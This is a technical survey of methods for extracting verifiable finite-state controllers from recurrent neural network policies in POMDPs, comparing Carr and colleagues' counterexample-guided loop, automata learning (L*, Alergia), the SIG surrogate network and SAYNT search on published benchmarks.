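Carr, Jansen and colleagues presented the first version of the loop in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They designed the controller's memory by hand, fixing in advance when the controller changes its node, so the network supplied only the actions. Under one rule, the controller moves to the next node whenever an observation repeats. They added the node to the environment's state, trained the network on sequences of observations and nodes, then read off the network's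 action probabilities for every pair of observation and node.

This rule would fail in the corridor example. The observation "corridor" repeats at every step, so the node records only the number of corridor steps, which is the same after either cue. At the junction, the controller therefore has no record of which way to turn, and it succeeds with probability 1/2 however many nodes it has.

In 2020 Carr and colleagues replaced the hand-made rule with a QBN, so that the memory update comes from the network too. They compared the two approaches on two families of test problems. In Maze(c), the agent sees only the walls next to it and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. In Grid(c), it starts at a random place in a c-by-c grid and can't see where it is until it reaches the goal. For Maze(10), the hand-designed controller had 11 nodes and an expected cost of 100, while the extracted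 one had five nodes and a cost of 23. For Grid(25), the hand-designed controller had 24 nodes and a cost of 531, while the extracted one had 16 nodes and a cost of 35. The hand-designed memory did slightly better in the smallest mazes, where its structure happened to suit the problem.

The 2021 version by Carr and colleagues adds training data that take the specification into account, and it has the largest experiments.

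### Learning from a policy that sees the state

Carr and colleagues train the network to imitate a policy for the underlying Markov decision process, which has the same states and actions as the POMDP but lets the agent see the state. Imitating an optimal POMDP policy would be ideal, but finding one is the original problem. Computing a policy for the Markov decision process is far easier, because value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its successors, can handle millions of states.

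The heuristic behind this choice goes by the name QMDP. Let Q_MDP(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full sight of every later state. An agent that is unsure of the state has a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the state is s. QMDP scores each action by its average value under this belief:

Q_a(b) = Σ_s b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a).

The score is too optimistic because it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. Carr and colleagues accept this because they only need a good first guess. Storm computes the policy that has access to the state, and their program generates runs from it. They keep only the observations and actions as training data, and an LSTM learns to predict each action from the observations and actions that came before it.

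This works well in the corridor. The teacher is given the state, junction-L or junction-R, so it always turns correctly. One recorded run might have the observations cue L, corridor, corridor, junction and the actions forward, forward, forward, left. The network isn't given the state, so it must learn to remember the cue to predict the last action, even though the teacher needs no memory.

Imitation is imperfect where the observations don't determine the teacher's action. In an example from the 2021 paper, the agent starts in one of three states that look alike, each with probability 1/3. The teacher goes up in two of them and down in the third, so at best the network can learn to go up with probability 2/3 on its first step. In the navigation experiments described below, the networks' accuracy on their training data was between 84% and 90%.

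For the largest grids, Carr and colleagues generated the training data in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so the observations and actions are the same in a grid of any size, and the policy can run unchanged in the larger grids.

### Collecting the critical pairs

If the controller fails, the probabilities from model checking show where. For a specification of the form P≥λ, a pair is critical if its probability of success is below some threshold, and for P≤λ, it is critical if the probability of the unwanted event is above the threshold. Carr and colleagues call the set of critical pairs a counterexample.

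The threshold can differ from λ and vary from state to state. A controller may succeed with probability 0.99 overall but rarely reach a few states from which it will almost certainly fail. The set of critical pairs can therefore be nonempty even when the specification holds.

Suppose the first extraction for the corridor gives a single-node controller that always turns left. It succeeds with probability 1 from every state on the left side and 0 from every state on the right, so the critical pairs are cue-R, corridor-R and junction-R, each paired with the single node. These pairs show where the controller fails, but not whether the network learned the wrong turn or learned the right one and the extraction lost the cue.

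### More memory or more data?

To decide between these explanations, Carr and colleagues measure the entropy of the controller's actions. If μ is the controller's distribution over the action set A at a critical pair, its entropy is

H(μ) = −Σ_a μ(a) · log_|A| μ(a).

Taking the logarithm to base |A| puts the result between 0 and 1. With four actions, a controller that always picks the same one has entropy 0. One that picks its favourite with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01 has entropy 0.12. A fair choice between two of the four has entropy 0.5, and a fair choice among all four has entropy 1. The test averages over the set Crit of critical pairs,

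H(Crit) = (1 / |Crit|) · Σ_{(n, s) ∈ Crit} H(μ_{n,s}),

and compares the average with a threshold η, which is 0.5 in the worked example of the 2021 paper.

If the entropy is above the threshold, the loop gathers more data, because a network that spreads its probability evenly over the actions probably had little training on that situation. If the entropy is at or below the threshold, the network seems to have learned which action to take, so the fault more likely lies in the extraction, and the loop adds memory. The always-left controller has entropy 0, so the loop adds memory, which is the right remedy.

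The test can go wrong, because too little memory can also make a controller random. Suppose the one-node controller flips a coin at the junction. There are three actions (forward, left and right), so the entropy there is log₃ 2 ≈ 0.63. If only the two junction pairs counted as critical, the average would exceed 0.5 and the loop would gather more data, although more data can't help a one-node controller. But all six pairs before the final states have success probability 1/2. If they all count as critical, the loop does add memory, but only because the four pairs where the agent can only go forward have entropy 0 and bring the average down to 0.21.

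Carr and colleagues found that controllers with more memory tended to act more randomly when the network was trained on few samples, but acted less randomly when it was trained on many. High entropy can therefore come from too little data or too little memory, so the test is best seen as a rule of thumb.

The outline of the 2020 paper states the rule backwards, with more memory for high entropy and retraining for low entropy. The introduction states it correctly. The later section that defines the test prints "greater than η" for more data and "greater than or equal to η" for more memory, which can't both be right. The worked example in that section shows that low entropy calls for more memory, because the loop adds a node to a one-node controller whose entropy of 0 is below the threshold of 0.5. The 2021 paper prints the correct inequality.

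The symbol B_h is also easy to misread because it has two meanings. In the description of the method, it is the number of units in the bottleneck, which allows up to 3^B_h memory nodes. In the experiments of the 2021 paper, it is the maximum number of memory nodes, so B_h = 1 means a controller with a single node. The default setting B_h = 8 would allow 6,561 nodes under the first definition, but the results only make sense if it allows eight.

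### New data from the critical states

When the entropy is high, the loop generates new runs that start in critical states, so that the network sees more of the situations in which the controller failed. It also changes the policy that produces these runs. For an observation z at which a critical decision occurs, Carr and colleagues choose new action probabilities π(a | z) by solving

maximise over π(· | z) the smallest p_s among all states s with O(s) = z,

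subject to p_s = Σ_a π(a | z) · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · p*(s′).

Here p*(s′) is the probability of success from s′ according to the last model check. So p_s is the probability of success from s if the agent uses the new action probabilities for one step and the old controller afterwards. The states with observation z look the same to the agent and have to share one distribution, and the program picks the distribution that is best for the worst-off state. It becomes an ordinary linear program with one extra variable t: maximise t, subject to t ≤ p_s for each of these states. (For a specification that puts an upper limit on a probability, the maximum and minimum have to change places.)

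At the corridor's junction, p_s is π(left | junction) for junction-L and π(right | junction) for junction-R. The smaller of the two is largest when both are 1/2, so the program replaces "always left" with a coin flip. This raises the worst case from 0 to 1/2 but leaves the overall probability of success at 1/2, as with every memoryless policy. Carr and colleagues use the change to produce better training data and don't expect it to solve the whole problem.

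In the corridor it would produce worse data, since the original teacher always turned correctly and the new one flips a coin. Starting in a critical state can also remove evidence the network needs, because a run that begins in junction-R doesn't contain the cue. A 2020 preprint by Carr and colleagues describes a simpler variant in which the state-seeing policy produces the new runs. In the corridor, that variant would at least give correct turns, and its runs from cue-R would contain the whole history.

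In all three problems for which the 2021 paper plots progress, retraining reduced the number of critical states from round to round and raised the probability of success or the expected reward, with little improvement after about eight rounds. The plots don't separate the effect of the linear program from the effect of having more data.

### Specifications that need an automaton

Some specifications require memory even if the agent observes the full state. For example, if a delivery robot has to visit G1 and then G2, the right move in a given grid cell depends on whether it has already been to G1. An automaton built from the formula can track this. Carr and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which reads the labels of the current state, such as "at G1", and updates its own state q. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if, for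 at least one pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often.

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, combine the automaton with the POMDP. The states of the combined model are pairs (s, q), and its transition function is

T′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise,

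where L(s) is the set of labels of s and Δ is the automaton's transition function. The environment moves as before, and the automaton keeps a record of the task alongside it. The agent's observations stay the same, so it has to infer q as well as s.

In the 2021 version of the loop, the teacher is a policy that sees both s and q. Each critical pair becomes a triple of memory node, environment state and automaton state. The diagnosis is more precise because it distinguishes a cell that is dangerous on the way to G1 from the same cell on the way back. New training runs can then start at the stage of the task where the controller failed.

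A specification with a single "until" or "eventually" doesn't need the automaton, because it is already a question of reaching certain states. The automaton made no noticeable difference in the navigation task, whose specification is a single "until". In Slippery(c), the robot has to go back and forth between G1 and G2 forever without hitting an obstacle, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. The automaton raised the probability of success in this task from 0.80 to 0.85 on the 4-by-4 grid and from 0.89 to 0.91 on the 5-by-5 grid. On the larger grids, the probability was already 0.98 or more and didn't change. The paper's text reports about 150% extra computing time, but its tables show increases between 11% and 132% for the tasks that need the automaton.

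For specifications about infinite behaviour, Bouton and colleagues choose target states by looking for maximal end components. These are the largest sets of states in which an agent that sees the state can stay forever while visiting every state in the set again and again. If such a set satisfies the acceptance condition, they call its states success states and compute the probability of reaching one. Carr and colleagues refer to this definition for their own check.

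However, a success state guarantees success only to an agent that can see the state. Suppose that in the corridor example, every correct turn leads to the goal and then to a new cue and corridor, a wrong turn leads to permanent failure, and the specification is to visit the goal infinitely often. An agent that sees the state can turn correctly forever, so every state except the failure state is a success state, including the initial states. Every controller therefore reaches a success state with probability 1, even one that flips a coin at each junction and is certain to fail eventually. To evaluate a given controller correctly, the check has to use the bottom strongly connected components of the induced chain, which are sets of states that the controller can never leave once it enters them. The Slippery results with the automaton are reliable only if the check did this.

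### Sound but incomplete

Every part of the loop except the model check is a heuristic. The teacher ignores partial observability, the extraction is approximate, the entropy test can misdiagnose the problem, and the linear program looks one step ahead. The loop is still sound, meaning that any controller it returns meets the specification in the model, because the check uses only the controller and the model. For the same reason, it is safe to train on data from a 10-by-10 grid, as long as the check uses the full-sized one. The guarantee for the controller doesn't automatically extend to the network.

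The loop is also incomplete, so it may find no controller even though one exists. This is unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable. Carr and colleagues stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds, or when a round brings too little improvement. If it ends without a controller, the specification may be impossible to meet, or the search may have failed.

### What the experiments found

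The main test problem is Navigation(c), in which an agent must reach a target in a c-by-c grid without hitting the fixed obstacles or the one obstacle that moves at random. The agent sees only whether each of the eight cells around it contains an obstacle, which gives 2⁸ = 256 observations. Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds and tried to get the probability of reaching the target safely as high as possible, instead of fixing a required probability. They compared the loop with PRISM-POMDP, a solver that approximates the optimum by dividing the space of beliefs into a grid. Each run had 12 GB of memory and at most 100,000 seconds.

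| Grid size c | PRISM-POMDP | Time (s) | Extraction loop | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 74 | 0.80 | 123 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1,035 | 0.92 | 160 |
| 5 | out of memory | – | 0.95 | 312 |
| 10 | out of memory | – | 0.85 | 2,561 |
| 20 | out of memory | – | 0.98 | 8,173 |
| 30 | out of memory | – | 0.97 | 61,350 |
| 40 | out of memory | – | out of time | – |

On the 4-by-4 grid, the loop came within 0.01 of the solver's result in less than a sixth of the time. The solver's 0.93 is the lower end of a range, so the true optimum may be higher. From the 5-by-5 grid onwards, there is no result to compare with, so nobody knows how far the loop's results are from optimal. None of these controllers would meet a requirement of 0.99.

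The value for the 10-by-10 grid is uncertain. The 2021 paper gives 0.85 and the 2020 paper gives 0.90, but both give the same running time to the hundredth of a second, so one of the values is probably a misprint.

The results table lists 4,045,840 states for Navigation(30), presumably the size of the induced chain. The POMDP itself is smaller, since Carr and colleagues give its size as c⁴, or 810,000 states for c = 30. The abstract's claim to handle POMDPs with "up to millions of states" therefore depends on which number one counts. The claim to handle models a thousand times larger than the solver could handle is true with either number.

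On the 5-by-5 grid, model checking took about two seconds, or 0.7%, of a full ten-round run lasting 312 seconds. Training and retraining the network took 66%, and extracting the controller and applying it to the model took 26%. Extraction and checking take a larger share of the time on larger models, and Navigation(40) ran out of time mainly because building and checking the chain took too long.

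Performance improved with more memory nodes, levelling off at six to eight in most test problems and at about two in Navigation(4). With the hand-designed memory used in 2019, extra nodes could lower performance. On the 10-by-10 grid, Carr and colleagues reached 0.79 with one node, 0.83 with two, 0.85 with four and 0.81 with eight. They note that larger controllers may need more training data.

### How close to optimal?

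According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the loop comes "within 2% of optimal benchmark values". The table below compares its results with the best value a solver found, where there is one. The last three rows come from the 2021 paper. Lower is better for costs, and higher is better for probabilities and rewards.

| Problem | Measure | Best solver | Extraction loop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
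| Maze(1) | cost | 4.30 | 4.33 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2) | cost | 5.23 | 5.34 | 2.1% |
| Maze(5) | cost | 12.04 | 13.29 | 10.4% |
| Grid(3) | cost | 2.88 | 2.90 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4) | cost | 4.13 | 4.20 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | cost | 5.42 | 5.91 | 9.0% |
| Navigation(4) | probability | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.1% |
| RockSample[4,4] | reward | 18.04 | 16.11 | 10.7% |
| RockSample[5,5] | reward | 19.23 | 15.00 | 22.0% |
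| RockSample[7,8] | reward | 21.46 | 19.53 | 9.0% |

Only four of the seven comparisons in the 2020 paper are within 2% of the optimum, and Maze(2) is just outside that range. In both the Maze and the Grid family, the gap is widest for the largest problem that a solver could handle. It would be risky to assume the loop stays that close to the optimum on the much larger problems where no solver can check it.

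The RockSample results are worse for a different reason. In RockSample[c, m], a rover explores a c-by-c grid with m rocks, some good and some bad. It earns a reward for drilling good rocks and for driving to the exit. It can't see which rocks are good, but it can use a step to check one with a noisy sensor. A teacher that sees the state, including which rocks are good, never checks any. The training data therefore contain no checks, and a network that imitates them doesn't learn to check.

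The same thing would happen in the corridor if the agent had to spend a step reading the cue from a sign. The teacher would walk past the sign because it already has the answer. In the recorded runs, identical observations would lead to left turns half the time and right turns the other half, so the best imitation would be a coin flip. Neither more memory nor more data from the same teacher would help. QMDP data can teach a network to use information it receives anyway, as in the original corridor, but not to look for it.

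Carr and colleagues worked around the problem by making the agent check the nearest rock from time to time, which they describe as far from optimal. Even so, the extracted controllers earned less than the hand-designed ones in all three versions of RockSample. On the 5-by-5 grid, the extracted controller earned 15.00 and the hand-designed one earned 18.40.

Hudák and colleagues credit this line of work with being the first to extract controllers from recurrent networks to obtain verified policies for POMDPs. They criticise it for training on policies with access to the state and for giving too little control over the controller's size. They could not run the method, so their experiments include no direct comparison. Their own system trains the network by reinforcement learning in the POMDP itself, where an agent earns more reward by reading the sign than by walking past it.

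## What other ways are there to extract a controller, and how do they compare?

Carr and colleagues' loop would work with any extraction method. Some researchers still cluster hidden states, as Zeng and colleagues did in 1993. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) does this for networks that turn one string into another. It gives each cluster its most common transition on each input symbol and splits clusters to resolve conflicting transitions.

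Marzari and Marchesini object that the effort of discretising a hidden state grows exponentially with its dimension. This is true of a grid, but for a QBN the exponent is the number of bottleneck units, which the user chooses. Automata learning and surrogate networks largely avoid the issue, because they build the controller from the observations that go into the network and the actions that come out.

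### Learning by queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds an automaton from two kinds of query. An output query runs the network on a chosen sequence of observations and records its action. An equivalence query compares a candidate controller with the network and returns a sequence on which they differ, if there is one.

The one-neuron corridor network's hidden state h starts at 0. L* fills in a table of this network's actions, with a row for each history and a column for each possible next observation.

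| History | Cue L | Cue R | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | forward | forward | forward | right |
| cue L | forward | forward | forward | left |
| cue R | forward | forward | forward | right |
| corridor | forward | forward | forward | right |
| cue L, corridor | forward | forward | forward | left |

Histories with identical rows share a node, so this table gives two nodes, with the empty history in the same node as cue R. Longer histories only repeat these two rows, so L* can build the two-node controller from the table. The table has no blanks because we can run the network even on sequences that never occur in the POMDP, such as one that starts with a junction.

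The equivalence query is much harder. A network that loses the cue after 80 corridor steps would produce the same table, and only about one run in 4,600 is long enough to reveal the difference.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* approximates this query with a search. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav divide the hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell, and build a second automaton from the cells. As in the grid method of Omlin and Giles, the first hidden state to enter a cell represents the whole cell. When the two automata disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which one is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample and L* extends its table. If the second automaton is wrong, the cells are too coarse, and a classifier splits one.

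Every counterexample found this way is a real difference between the automaton and the network, so the automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour requires. A QBN can produce a machine that is more complicated than necessary, as it did with the 50-node machine for Tracker. However, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, because the search does not continue from a cell it has already visited. If the hidden state drifts slowly inside one cell, as it might in the network that forgets after 80 steps, the search can end before the drift has any effect.

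Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. Koul and colleagues had trouble with grammars 5 and 6, though they used different, smaller networks. In a wider test of 54 random regular languages, with a limit of 30 seconds, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's procedure ended with exactly the right automaton 36 times. In one case it stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

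The procedure can also reveal that a network has learned the wrong rule. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search quickly found that it accepts "25.net". L* could not describe this network compactly, however. After 178 seconds, its automaton had 134 states and was close to random in accuracy, even on the training strings. L* treats every output as exact, so each irregularity in the network's behaviour can add states.

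This is a problem for policies that choose actions at random. L* can treat a probability distribution over actions as a single output, as Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) do in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*. But they learn from strategies computed by Storm, in which the same distributions recur exactly. A network's probabilities usually change a little with every new observation, so hardly any two rows would be identical unless one rounded the probabilities first.

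Using a strategy from Storm also makes the equivalence query exact, because the query only has to compare the controller with the strategy once for each belief that Storm explored. More than 80% of the controllers that Bork and colleagues learned had fewer than ten nodes. In one case, a 12-node controller replaced a 4,517-state strategy.

Storm stops exploring at some depth, which leaves gaps in the strategy. Bork and colleagues tried two ways of filling them. One copies the mix of actions that the controller uses elsewhere for the same observation. The other leaves the action open and merges as many nodes as possible. In a grid problem, copying raised the probability of success from 0.75 to 0.90, while merging lowered it to 0.67. In a refuelling problem, both raised it from 0.14 to 0.23. The choice of method can therefore change a controller's value substantially, even if the rest of the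 controller matches the strategy exactly.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) extends L* to recorded robot demonstrations and learns a Mealy machine with random transitions. It answers L*'s queries from those demonstrations, so it has no direct answer for a sequence that none of them contains.

### Merging recorded histories

Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, also learns from recordings, but it tolerates randomness because it compares frequencies. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) adapted it to systems with inputs and outputs, and learned models of an environment with actions as the inputs. Hudák and colleagues learn a policy instead, so they use observations as the inputs and actions as the outputs.

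Alergia first arranges the recorded runs in a prefix tree. All runs start at the root, and two runs share a path as long as their observations and actions agree. Of 1,000 recorded corridor runs, about 500 pass through the node for cue L, and about 50 of those reach the junction without any corridor step.

Next, Alergia looks for nodes it can merge. Suppose a certain observation occurred n₁ times at one node and n₂ times at another, and the network responded with a certain action f₁ and f₂ times. In the version by Mao and colleagues, the two nodes are compatible if

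|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ · ln(2/ε))

for every observation and action, and if all their matching successors are compatible too. The parameter ε limits the risk of keeping two nodes apart that are really the same.

At the junction, the network turned left on all 50 visits after cue L and on none of the 50 visits after cue R. The left-turn frequencies for the two cue nodes therefore differ by 1, which exceeds the bound of 0.38 at ε = 0.05, so Alergia keeps the nodes separate. The node for cue L and the one a corridor step later both show only left turns, so Alergia merges them, and the corridor becomes a loop. With seven or fewer junction visits at each node, though, the bound would be above 1, and Alergia would treat even "always left" and "always right" as compatible. Hudák and colleagues replace the bound with a χ² test, a standard test of whether two samples have the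 same distribution. This test separates nodes better but gives slightly larger controllers.

Missing data can cause a wrong merge. In the corridor, only cues occur at the root, and only corridors and junctions occur after a cue. The root and the cue nodes therefore share no observations, so there is no evidence against merging them. Both cue nodes can merge with the root if the test always uses the counts from the original tree, as Mao and colleagues do, and the nodes have no labels, as in a Mealy machine. The controller then no longer stores which cue appeared. Pooling the counts after each merge would prevent this, because once the root has absorbed the node for cue L, its counts include left turns, and the node for cue R fails the test.

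If the network behaves exactly like some finite controller, Alergia is guaranteed to converge to that controller as the amount of data grows. Mao and colleagues add that, in their setting, the probabilities of all LTL formulas also converge to the true ones. The one-neuron corridor network does behave exactly like a finite controller. It would not if its probability of turning left depended on the exact value of h, because h takes infinitely many values.

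The argument also assumes that every input keeps occurring in every state and that runs have no maximum length. In a POMDP, the environment determines which observations can come next, and Hudák and colleagues' simulator normally ends a run after about 600 steps. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it gives no error bound for a finite dataset.

Mao and colleagues recovered all 437 states of a simulated slot machine from 640,000 recorded symbols. They then gave one reel two kinds of bar that looked the same but affected the other reels differently. This violated Alergia's assumption that the inputs and outputs determine the next state, and in one situation the learned model put the chance of getting three bars at 0.07 when the true chance was 0.30. A recurrent policy normally satisfies this assumption because its memory update is not random.

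### A surrogate network with a fixed number of nodes

Automata learning tends to work poorly when there are many observations and actions, and the user can't easily control the size of Alergia's controllers. Hudák and colleagues therefore developed an alternative, the self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network (SIG). This second network learns to predict the original network's recorded actions from the observations. Its memory is a vector m with one entry per memory node, and the user sets the number of nodes in advance.

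This vector has to be the only thing that passes from one step to the next. Otherwise, it may not contain all the memory the task requires. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* reports that in a task requiring two bits of memory, a discrete summary of an ordinary recurrent network's hidden state contained only 1.06 bits, while the continuous hidden state carried the rest.

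At each step, SIG computes a vector p of scores for the possible next nodes, and the finished controller draws the next node from the distribution Softmax(p). One way to make such a draw is to add random noise g_i to each score and pick the node with the highest total. If the noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, each node wins with exactly the right probability. But picking the highest total is a jump, like rounding, and gives almost no gradient. During training, SIG therefore uses

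m = Softmax((p + g) / τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature.

Suppose two nodes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Their scores can be the logarithms, −0.36 and −1.20. If the noise is 0.2 and 0.6, the totals are −0.16 and −0.60, and the first node's is higher. With τ = 1, m is about (0.61, 0.39), a blend of the two nodes. With τ = 0.1, it is about (0.99, 0.01). The formula is smooth in p, so training can adjust every score. Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature during training so that m approaches a single node.

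They designed SIG to fix three faults of the QBN:

- A QBN's possible codes multiply with every added unit. SIG has as many nodes as the user asks for.
- A QBN's memory updates are deterministic, whereas SIG learns a distribution over next nodes. Randomness can replace some memory. To wait about ten steps, a deterministic controller has to count them, but a random one can wait in a single node and leave it with probability 0.1 at each step.
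- The straight-through estimator gives a biased gradient. SIG uses the true gradient of a smooth formula.

The last fix has a drawback, which Hudák and colleagues acknowledge. During training, m is a blend of nodes, while the finished controller is always in exactly one node. The fix therefore replaces the mismatch in the gradient with one in the memory, and this new mismatch shrinks as the temperature falls.

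After training, they read the controller off the network one entry at a time. For every node n and observation z, they

1. set m to 1 for node n and 0 for all others,
2. feed m and z into the network and record its action probabilities as α(· | n, z),
3. record its probabilities for the next node as δ(· | n, z).

The last step removes nodes that the controller can never reach. There are no blanks to fill, unlike in the tables that Koul and colleagues recorded. But some combinations of node and observation never occurred in training, so the network's outputs for them are guesses. The controller follows these guesses if such a combination occurs, and the model check takes them into account.

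*Differentiable Exact Learning* uses a similar design to learn algorithms. Its softmax transducer has a matrix of state-transition probabilities for each input symbol. Keeping only the most likely transition from each state gives a deterministic controller. The researchers trained such networks on recorded steps of binary arithmetic and of a program that simulates Turing machines, and they proved that the resulting controllers are correct on inputs of any length. These tasks have a known right answer to check the controller against, but most POMDPs don't.

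One could also train the discrete network from the start. Hudák and colleagues tried this with SIG, but the network explored poorly and learned much more slowly. Training a network with purely discrete memory to imitate an expert is also unreliable when it has to remember something for many steps. In one benchmark in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory*, the agent had to remember two or three bits for 100 steps, and none of 32 training runs succeeded.

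### Lexpop from training to model check

Lexpop trains its recurrent network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change the policy. After each update it needs new runs from the new policy, so training takes a lot of simulation. Storm can simulate a POMDP but was too slow for this, so Hudák and colleagues use it only to read the model and convert it into arrays of transition probabilities. Their own simulator then runs 256 copies of the environment in parallel.

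The network is small, with 32 LSTM units between two ordinary layers of 64 neurons. Its training reward differs from the specification. In problems about reaching a target, the agent gets a reward of 40 when it arrives and no penalty for failing, because penalties made it too cautious. Training also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, because it was unstable without discounting. Neither change affects the soundness of the result, because Storm checks the controller against the original specification.

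After training, Lexpop records 4,001 steps in each of 256 environments, just over a million in total. In the corridor this would give about 90,000 runs, of which two or three would have a hundred or more corridor steps. Alergia and SIG learn from the same recording. The recorded policy differs slightly from the trained one because some actions are unavailable in some states. In training, the simulator replaces an unavailable action with a random available one. For the recording, Hudák and colleagues instead remove unavailable actions from the network's choices, which made extraction more stable but slightly affected performance.

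Storm then builds the induced Markov chain of the extracted controller and computes its value. Unlike the loop of Carr and colleagues, this version of Lexpop goes through the steps only once. (A separate version for uncertain models does repeat them.)

### Searching for a controller without a network

Since the model is known, one can also search for a good controller directly. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines two ways of doing this in a tool called SAYNT.

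One part of SAYNT uses Storm to explore beliefs. From the initial belief, Storm computes which belief follows from each action and observation. This turns the POMDP into a decision process whose states are beliefs, and since the agent can always work out its belief, nothing is hidden any more. In the corridor there are only a few beliefs, because an agent that remembers the cue always knows the state. Most POMDPs have far too many, often infinitely many, so Storm has to stop somewhere. Where it stops, at a belief b, it assumes that the agent switches to a controller that is already known. The value of doing so is

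V(b) = max_n Σ_s b(s) · p(s, n),

where p(s, n) is the controller's probability of success from state s and node n.

The other part, PAYNT, searches through all controllers with one node, then with two, and so on. It evaluates sets of controllers at once, using a model in which the agent may switch to a different controller from the set at every step. No single controller in the set can do better than this agent, so if the agent does no better than the best controller found so far, PAYNT can discard the entire set. Otherwise it splits the set and continues. In one small example, PAYNT covered about 20 billion candidates in 545 model checks.

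SAYNT alternates between Storm and PAYNT. PAYNT first tries the actions that Storm's policy uses, which cut the number of model checks by a factor of ten in one example. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers to get better values for the beliefs where it stops exploring. In a test problem built to be hard for both, Storm alone found a controller with an expected cost of 18,870, PAYNT alone found one with 8,223, and SAYNT found the optimum, 4,805.

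But the search space grows exponentially with the number of observations. The model with the largest search space in the Lexpop experiments, evade-n17, has 158,000 observations and seven actions. If every action were always available, the number of deterministic policies without memory would have more than 130,000 digits.

### What the benchmark shows

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT on seven POMDPs of up to 520,000 states, with 30 minutes for each run. Lexpop took about 23 minutes to train a policy and between two and eight to extract a controller. The researchers ran Lexpop with ten random seeds and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. They ran SAYNT once because it is deterministic. Higher is better in every row of the table. The first four rows are expected rewards, with costs as negative numbers, and the last three are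 probabilities of reaching a target.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
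| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The controllers' values come from model checking. The networks' values are averages over simulated runs, so the 1.00 for intercept-16 does not prove that the network always succeeds. All SIG controllers had three nodes, the maximum that Hudák and colleagues allowed.

On the five largest models, both extraction methods beat SAYNT with every seed. The reported p-value of 0.00098 implies this, because it equals 1/1,024, the probability of ten heads in ten coin tosses. On maze-10, neither method differed significantly from SAYNT. On rocks-16, SAYNT beat Lexpop with every seed, and SIG's cost was 32% higher than SAYNT's. The network itself was almost as far behind, so extraction explains little of the gap.

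SAYNT did best on the two smallest models. Hudák and colleagues enlarged intercept and evade to study problems beyond the reach of existing solvers. On the large models, they found that SAYNT relied mainly on a memoryless policy from the start of its run and could not improve on it. These results show that reinforcement learning still works at a size where SAYNT's search stalls, but not that it finds better controllers when both methods can make progress.

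They also don't show how close Lexpop comes to the optimum. For network-3-8-20, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a lower bound of 4.31 on the expected cost. SIG's controller has an expected cost of 7.70, so the best possible controller might be only slightly better or might have little more than half that expected cost.

SIG did significantly better than Alergia on four of the seven models: rocks-16, both network models and intercept-16. On network-5-10-8, the extracted controller's cost was 0.15 above the network's with SIG and 1.20 above it with Alergia. The other three models showed no significant difference, although Alergia used 20 nodes for maze-10 and SIG only three. Smaller controllers are also faster to verify, and Alergia's took up to six times as long as SIG's. The table doesn't include a memoryless, single-node controller, so it's unclear how much of SIG's success depends on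 memory.

Hudák and colleagues could not run Carr and colleagues' method, and the benchmark includes no other QBN. The argument that SIG improves on QBNs is therefore based on the design rather than a direct comparison. Testing it would require using both methods to extract controllers from the same trained networks.

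## How closely does the extracted controller match the network?

Koul and colleagues compared their machines with the original networks by score, and Hudák and colleagues compare theirs by value. Both are averages, and a verifier usually needs something more specific. A controller can match its network in at least four respects:

- average return: both earn the same reward on average;
- actions on sampled histories: both choose the same actions when they receive the same recorded observations;
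- distribution over runs: every possible run is equally likely under both;
- verdict: both meet the specification, or both violate it.

Equal distributions over runs guarantee the rest. If H_t is the history of observations and actions up to step t, a run has the probability

P(s₀) · π(a₀ | H₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | H₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Only the factors π depend on the policy. So if two policies have the same action probabilities after every history that can occur, they produce the same runs equally often, and every formula has the same probability under both. Average return and sampled actions are much easier to compare, but a match on either doesn't guarantee the same verdict.

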